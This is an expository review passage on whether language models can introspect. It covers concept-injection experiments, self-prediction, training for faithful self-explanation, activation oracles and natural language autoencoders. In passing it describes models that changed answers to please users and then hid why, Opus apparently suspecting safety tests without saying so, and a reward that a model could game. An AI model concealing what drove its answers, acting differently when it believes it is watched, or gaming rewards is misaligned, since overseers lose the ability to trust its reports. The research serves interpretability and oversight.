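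Another experiment produced a result close to Nisbett and Wilson's. Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for saying it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations, which is a form of access to them.

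### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and Gemma reported an injection in about 39 per cent of trials.

By default, certain features in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gate features, push Gemma towards answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection. A very large number of features in the layers just after the injection respond to different kinds of disturbance, each contributing a little evidence. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others have more to do with interjections and changes of tone. Together, the features in these earlier layers suppress the gate features, and once the gate features are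 weak enough, Gemma answers "Yes".

The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to their normal level during an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, and Gemma then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of them. Its report depended on the state of the gates, which normally accompanies an injection but can occur without one.

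Gemma named the concept largely without the gates. To study naming separately, the researchers began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let it fill in the topic. It named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time, and 46.2 per cent after they reset the gates. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming improved when they injected it in later layers. This makes sense, because adding a "bread" vector near the output makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has detected the vector.

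Training seems to have given Gemma the ability to detect injections and then partly hidden it. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo, first began to answer differently in trials with and without an injection when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But training also teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A low detection rate in an ordinary chat therefore underestimates what a model can detect.

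### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that a model can know that something has changed without knowing what, which could happen if it detects an injection by one route and names it by another. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, though Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Qwen's rate of correct naming peaked at 13.9 per cent and Llama's at 12.9 per cent.

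Their best evidence comes from the wrong answers. If a model had vaguely detected the concept, its wrong guesses should be related words, such as "flour" for bread. Instead, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked just to name a word, so it seems to have been giving its default answer. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The other guesses tended to be common words for pleasant, concrete things, whatever the injected concept was.

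The timing of the guesses fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones appeared 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. The injection continued while Qwen was writing, so it had time to push the right word into the reply. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at the later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.

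Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds but make up what it was. The comparison fits the case of "apple", but their claim that detection is entirely independent of content may be too strong. For injections at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detected injections most often (layer 30), stopping the injection early didn't significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept evidently outlasted the injection. Some of the features that suppress Gemma's gates are also specific to certain concepts, even though they all suppress the same "No".

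The models also said yes to some strange questions. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it gave these answers, so a tendency to say yes can't account for all of its detections at that layer. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

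### An altered activation or an odd prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual in exactly the trials where someone had altered the model's activations, so a correct "yes" can't show which of the two the model detected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated them by adding trials in which only the prompt was unusual. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they didn't alter its activations directly.

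Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, whose activations are accessible only inside Anthropic. Of the open-weight models they tried, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved most like Claude on the original task. They detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms. But both often mistook the odd prompt for an injected thought. The question may have caused this error, because it offered no better answer. The researchers therefore let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and favoured "altered activations", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when given the three options.

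This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to report tampering, but it is less clear that it counts against introspection. An instruction to be obsessed with bread also changes a model's activations, since every prompt does. A model that then reported an unexpected thought about bread would be right about its state but wrong about the cause, as a person can be when reporting a headache. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

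Singh and colleagues' deeper objection would apply even if the models had passed. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be reliable and would depend directly on its internal state, but the program just reacts to a number, and nothing in it represents the fact that its state is unusual. A model could detect injections in a similarly simple way. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence is insufficient to show introspection in this strong sense, but they don't claim that models are incapable of it. They want researchers to find a separate process inside the model that represents the model's other states, as Macar and colleagues had begun to do.

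### Finding the altered position

Two studies from late 2026 avoid some of these problems by asking where a change occurred. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model answer that question.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled words. The labels were digits, letters or number words, in normal or shuffled order. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They took the answer from the model's scores for its first output token, so the model had no earlier output to draw clues from and no second model had to judge the reply.

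| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one | Lowest "none" score for any set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time, so all three models could often find the change. But when the labels were shuffled digits, Llama also named a position in about 87 per cent of the trials without an injection, which is a worrying rate of false alarms. The scores for injected trials also come from concepts on which each model had done well in earlier tests, so they would probably be lower for random concepts.

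Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the units in an attention block that each select which earlier positions to read from. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but made these later heads read from just after a second word, the models most often reported the second word, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. Resetting the middle-layer heads to their state without the injection suppressed reports of any position, even when the later heads still carried the location.

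This partly meets the demand for mechanistic evidence. Whether it is evidence of introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the heads represent the model's state or merely react to it. When Zou and colleagues put the concept's own word into the list without an injection, the models rarely picked that position. But an odd word is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

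The other study, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and examines how hard the task is. The researchers showed models from the OLMo 3 family nine short sentences, such as "The cat sleeps on the couch," and altered the activations on one of them. They compared the model's answer about which sentence was altered with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

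Early in the training of the 32-billion-weight version, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of its training on text, the model's answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time and the probe's 99.1 per cent. The information was therefore present long before the model's answers reflected it. The model's score also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change, and fell to 37.7 per cent when they altered layer 6 instead of the first layer.

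The probe even worked on an untrained network with random weights, where it found the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. Attention spreads a large disturbance to later positions, and the traces differ enough for a classifier to tell where the disturbance came from. An untrained network can't answer questions, so these traces don't require any ability to introspect. A model could therefore find the altered sentence by learning to read one obvious signal, with no wider access to its own computation, although the probe's success doesn't prove that the trained model uses these traces.

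### Could an outsider do as well?

People who ask a model about itself hope to learn something they could not easily find out by other means. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

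Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025). Under that definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. They object with the example of a man whose temperature was taken while he slept. He wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says that he has a fever. His temperature caused his report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

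Comsa and Shanahan's own example also involved temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's tokens. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues tried this with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always said the temperature was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

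This makes the difference between the definitions clear, but it is a weak test of introspection. The software applies the temperature after the model computes its scores for the next token, so the setting isn't part of the activations. Even a model with perfect access to its activations would have to guess the temperature from the text.

The stricter standard casts more doubt on the results for altered sentences. Rubin and colleagues' probe was more accurate than the model and took very little computation to run, but it needed access to the activations and several hundred labelled examples. Song and colleagues compare the model only with outsiders who have no special knowledge of the situation, and it is debatable whether the probe had such knowledge.

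Some tests that seem to require access to activations can be solved from the input alone. In one such test, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then showed the model some sentences with their groups and had it predict the group for new ones. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the word vectors that enter the model's first layer, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

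They found the same problem with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of whether models can predict how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris is given a prompt claiming that it is Rome. The model then has to predict which of three levels of strength its activations show for one of the two answers. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time about the true answer and 42 per cent about the false one. A classifier given only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting claim, scored 57 and 50 per cent. The model may still have consulted its own activations, but its scores are not evidence that it did.

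Another way to test for privileged access is to have models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without actually responding. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on that behaviour did. But a model could do this by working out its response internally and then describing some property of it, such as its second word. That would be privileged access to what the model is about to say, but it wouldn't help the model explain why.

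*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for results of this kind. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. In the paper's tests of linguistic knowledge, models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any special training, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2 per cent of the time). The questions included which word would come fifth in a model's reply and which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The comparison doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation.

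Another of their experiments shows how a model can acquire such knowledge without observing its internal states. They trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with randomly chosen words. The model then got better at predicting its first word when asked, although its training had never included that question. Learning the behaviour had apparently also taught the model to describe it.

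### From a planted word to a method

Plunkett and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can report how it makes a decision. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Every option had five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The score of an option was:

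w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here the x's are the option's features and the w's are Macbeth's weights. The models received 50 of Macbeth's choices but not the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to predict his preferences.

The researchers then estimated the weights each model was using from a new set of choices, and separately asked the model to state them. The models had no earlier choices in their context to infer the weights from. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, not far below the best human result. The correlation was close to zero for the original models, which had never learned Macbeth's taste.

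This is real knowledge about what drives the models' decisions, and it is much more useful than detecting a planted word. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training may have taught the models to prefer low ceilings and also to say that they do, just as Qwen learned to predict its first word. Similarly, a person can know that they prefer window seats without having observed their own thinking when they last booked one. Such knowledge describes how a model usually decides, and could be wrong about a particular case.

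To explain a particular answer, a model has to report several internal states and how each led to the next. Haiku, for example, would have had to report both of the parallel paths it used to add 36 and 59, and how it combined them. In concept injection, a model has to report at most that there was a change, where it was, or which single concept it involved. Even if Haiku could have named every concept active during the sum, a list containing "about 92" and "ends in 5" would not show how they produced 95.

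Detecting a disturbance is also different from observing normal operation. The mechanism in Gemma responds when something pushes the model's activations away from what would be expected in context. When a model adds two numbers in its usual way, there is no such disturbance, so this kind of detector would not respond. It might therefore help a model notice tampering without helping it explain how it does arithmetic. The experiment in which Opus 4.1 checked whether it had meant to say "bread" is somewhat closer to ordinary use because the model compared a word with its earlier activations, though it only had to judge whether the two matched.

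A better test would change the model's method without changing its answer. Suppose researchers could alter GPT-4o's activations during one of Macbeth's decisions so that ceiling height had no effect, but he would still choose the same flat. They would then ask the model how much ceiling height had counted in that decision. If it gave the weight it had learned in training, it would be describing how it usually decides, but if it answered that ceiling height had not counted, it would be reporting something about the computation that it could not have learned from its training, the question or its own answer.

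## Can training make descriptions of a model's computation accurate?

Plunkett and colleagues measured GPT-4o's preferences, then trained it on correct reports of them, which made its reports more accurate. Other researchers have tried the same kind of training with questions about a model's internal workings, using experiments on the model to find the correct answers to train on.

### Predicting the results of experiments

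In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained "explainer" models to answer questions about a "target" model. Some questions are about what a feature stands for. For these, the explainer receives the feature's vector in place of a word and has to describe the inputs that activate the feature, such as "city names".

Other questions are about patching, which means overwriting some of a model's activations with activations from another input. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace one of its activations with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In the remaining questions, the target gets a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts what would happen to the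 answer without the hint.

In each case, Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target, and other models for comparison, on the measured answers. The table gives the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

| Explainer | Patched activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

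Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

For the questions about features, the target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model compared each description with an existing label. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained copy scored 76.2 and an untrained copy scored 40.1. Reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data gave a score of 58.5. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger and more capable model, scored 63.9. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings and that training can bring it out.

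Their other results complicate this conclusion. The 70B model uses longer vectors than the target, so it needed a learned conversion. When the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1, close to the copy's, though a clear gap remained when the models had to describe whole activations instead of single features. Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, scored 77.0, explaining the target as well as the target's own copy did. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, as Li and colleagues suggest, and a closely related model can have those too.

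With the hints, a copy of Qwen has an even simpler advantage over Llama. It can predict how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess what a different model would say. The copy's prediction may well be right, but the copy can make it without observing how the hint affected Qwen's answer.

Self-explanation also needed much less data, which matters because each correct answer requires an experiment or a labelled feature. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama's copy reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores, compared with 24 to 66 per cent for Qwen. Still, Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases people must check these explanations with more rigorous methods.

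### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the question mentions the hint. But a user who just asks "Why did you choose that?" depends on the model to mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward.

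In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan did it to be helpful. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and suppose that the model now says Jordan did it to take credit. Since nothing else changed, the word must have made the difference. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is:

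r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The model gets nothing if it leaves out a word that mattered or mentions one that didn't. The insertion changed the answer in half the examples, so a model that always mentioned it would be right only half the time.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between I and M, which was near zero before training. For inserted words, training raised it to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a correlation of 0.536 means it is right about 77 per cent of the time.

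In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed the answer. The correlations rose to 0.537 and 0.552, but when the models had to explain their answers, they still failed to name the words that had influenced them. Learning to detect an influence evidently didn't teach them to disclose it. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports identical correlations under both kinds of training (0.664 and 0.607), which is odd and may be a copying error.

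It is unclear whether the trained models report truthfully or have learned what this particular test rewards. The training carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to a new kind of influence. Llama's correlation on hints was only 0.178 after it was trained on inserted words. Training on hints did not help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues see the 0.178 as a sign that Llama had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences, but a model that could observe what had driven its answer should do much better. The models may mostly have learned which kinds of insertion tend to sway them, which an outsider could learn from the same examples. If so, their reports could be true in familiar cases and fail without warning for new kinds of influence.

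The test can also reward a false explanation. A program checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so "the word 'secretly' made no difference" would apparently count as a mention. The researchers measured each insertion's influence only once, before training, so a model could improve its score by changing its decisions instead of its explanations. The researchers did not measure how much the decisions changed.

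### Asking questions about activations

Both studies needed a measured answer for every training example. An activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words, is meant to be useful when nobody has measured the answer.

An activation oracle takes activations from a target model and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers train it on questions they can answer from the text that produced the activations, then ask it about things they don't know. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a test in which an oracle had to find a secret word from the activations of a model trained to give hints about the word without ever stating it.

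Oracles have been less successful with questions about why a model gave an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested one on models that had changed their answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these cases from honest reasoning. When researchers asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it answered mainly from its own general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data only modestly reduced invented and vague answers.

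The question can also prompt an invented answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the question alone. This is one reason to want a verbaliser that describes an activation without being asked a question.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such a system at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two networks. The verbaliser is a copy of the target model that receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. It never receives the text the target was processing. The reconstructor, another copy of the target with its later layers removed, receives only the description and tries to recover h. *Natural Language Autoencoders*,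 Anthropic's announcement of the method, calls this process of going from activation to text and back a round trip.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. Training doesn't require a person to say what the activation means. The reconstructor is trained to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that gave the smaller error.

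The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / V

V is the error from guessing the average activation every time. A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text before each activation and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. This alone raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The descriptions read like accounts of a model's thoughts partly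 because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about those thoughts.

### What the descriptions helped to find

NLAs have nevertheless led researchers to facts they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker even before that word, and long before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

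They also used an NLA on the case in which Opus reported 491 although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it, which matched the attribution graph.

In another experiment, Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of Opus's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Opus's activations. About half the time, Opus ended the couplet with the new rhyme, so the description had identified something that affected what Opus wrote.

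In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic on activations to test whether verbalisers respond to the activation itself. For example, they would take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman". The verbaliser named the expected fourth word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words (here "king" and "woman") named the expected one even more often, so the verbaliser was not just listing the words in the sum.

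An NLA can reveal information that the target model fails to report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the essay.

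### A false sentence with a perfect score

These successes don't show that a description is true whenever the reconstruction is good. Suppose a verbaliser receives an activation from the moment when Haiku adds 36 and 59, and writes, "The model is adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1." The reconstructor has learned what Haiku's activations look like for each pair of numbers. It reads "36 and 59", outputs exactly h, and the error is zero. Now suppose the verbaliser had written "by combining an estimate with the last digit" instead. The reconstructor would again need only the two numbers:

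‖h − R("36 + 59, by carrying")‖² = ‖h − R("36 + 59, by estimate and last digit")‖² = 0

Both descriptions earn the highest possible reward, even though the first is false and the second is true. The reconstructor doesn't need to know the method because, in this example, Haiku adds every pair of numbers in the same way, so the method doesn't help to distinguish one activation from another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a model works, since the model's method may be exactly what its activations have in common.

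Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the verbaliser could replace the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little or no loss in reconstruction accuracy.

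One reply is that changing a description can change the model's behaviour, as with the rabbit and the mouse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave Opus a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a formula rewarding even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered Opus's activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced Opus's choice, but they point out that it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that all of these might respond to the change in the same way. The evidence also comes from the intervention, so it would be equally strong if the reconstruction score were unknown.

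Their strongest point is about beliefs and intentions that nobody can observe directly. On many safety tests, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus suspected a test even though it never mentioned one. These descriptions became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This fits the idea that Opus believed it was being tested, but a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would give the same results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. That is good advice for a wrong-language answer, where someone can search the training data, but much harder to follow for a hidden belief.

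### The right activation with the wrong details

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system, described in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). Chalnev had it describe 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation, and found that the closest match among the originals was the right one 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet in one case the system described a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob as one about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the high score mostly confirms that the system can recover activations from its descriptions, not that the descriptions are good.

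A description may pick out one activation among 1,000 by giving little more than the general topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a harder test, which used a released NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The verbaliser's description fitted better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it fitted better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this small advantage could be luck.

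In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from another released NLA. Only about 2 per cent of the claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Even so, the reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the general meaning of the description.

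Many of the details are also unsupported. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare descriptions with the text that produced the activations. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 per cent of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description gave three other names.

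The same descriptions were still useful. A model that read only the description could choose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Evidently, even wrong details in a description can convey a lot about an activation.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting broad themes more than specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words more than those that appear once. True claims did recur more often in their data, but those claims were about the text, and the pattern may not hold for claims about the model's computation.

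A claim with no support in the text may still be true of the activation, which might contain an association or a prediction that the text never mentions. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore calls a description of dogs "implausible" rather than "false" when the text is a baking recipe. This possibility makes the descriptions harder to check but gives no reason to believe them.

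Chalnev's arithmetic test also showed that a verbaliser can leave out information contained in the activation. Given the activation at the end of a problem like "4 * 7 =", the verbaliser mostly produced numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. Yet for problems of medium difficulty, a simple classifier could read the first digit of the answer from the same activation every time. A verbaliser could also infer which problem the target was reading, solve it itself, and report a result that the target had not yet calculated.

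### Changing what earns a reward

The most direct way to make descriptions more accurate is to reward true claims. Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check claims against the text, and they rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But when they used the extra reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

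None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA clearly raised its score on a test of whether its descriptions reveal what caused an answer. They gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong answer in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They also had another model judge from the NLA's description whether the square had influenced Qwen. They suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered in other circumstances.

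In another of their tests, Qwen had to answer maths problems immediately, without written reasoning, and the NLA described its activation just before the answer. A description counted as a success if it mentioned a plausible technique for the problem, such as Vieta's formula. The test did not check whether Qwen had used that technique, so a description could succeed even if it named the wrong method. By this standard, a description of Haiku carrying the 1 would succeed.

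Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual objective can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down, with equal probability. A description that says "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. For activations of length 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is:

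2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In this example μ is zero, so the error is 2 with or without the word "horizontal".

Their system, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, but the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. The word "horizontal" is now enough for the reconstructor to identify the true direction, so it earns a reward. Across three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims increased less than with the usual objective.

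This is an improvement, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording. It also wouldn't correct the false description of Haiku's addition. If Haiku always adds the same way, naming the method doesn't rule out any activations, however noisy the copy is.

Dingeto's repair changes the target model instead of the verbaliser. The method, called RECAP, is a form of decodability supervision, which means training a model so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. Simple classifiers try to read these facts while the target is still learning, and the target learns to minimise:

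language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The number w sets how much weight the classifiers get. Dingeto first tried this on small models that read made-up stories, where every fact was known. Without RECAP, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, so the reconstruction depended on false wording. (Denamganaï found no sign of such a code in a released NLA, where rewording the descriptions did little harm.) With RECAP, new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

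The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. New verbalisers were right about the chosen facts 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with nearly zero without RECAP. RECAP helped more with checking the descriptions. A newly trained classifier scored true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims that the reconstructor would accept, the classifier still scored true claims higher 95 per cent of the time, while without RECAP it did no better than chance.

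But developers have to choose the facts before training, and someone who already knows which fact they want can read it from the classifier without the verbaliser's description. The facts in the Pythia experiment were about words in the text, and such facts are much easier to specify in advance than a method nobody has discovered yet.

A reward for describing the right method would have to depend on something that differs between methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest also training verbalisers to predict the results of patching experiments, as Li and colleagues trained their explainers to do. If Haiku had carried the 1, suppressing its last-digit features should have disturbed its estimate of the sum, but the estimate stayed mostly intact. A verbaliser that assumed Haiku carried the 1 would therefore predict the wrong result and lose the reward.

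The verbaliser might still learn to predict the result correctly while continuing to write about carrying, much as Cheah and colleagues' models learned to detect an influence without mentioning it. A second model could prevent this by making the prediction from the description alone. The verbaliser would then get the reward only if its description helped the second model predict what happened inside Haiku.

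## What can interpretability methods confirm, and what can they not?

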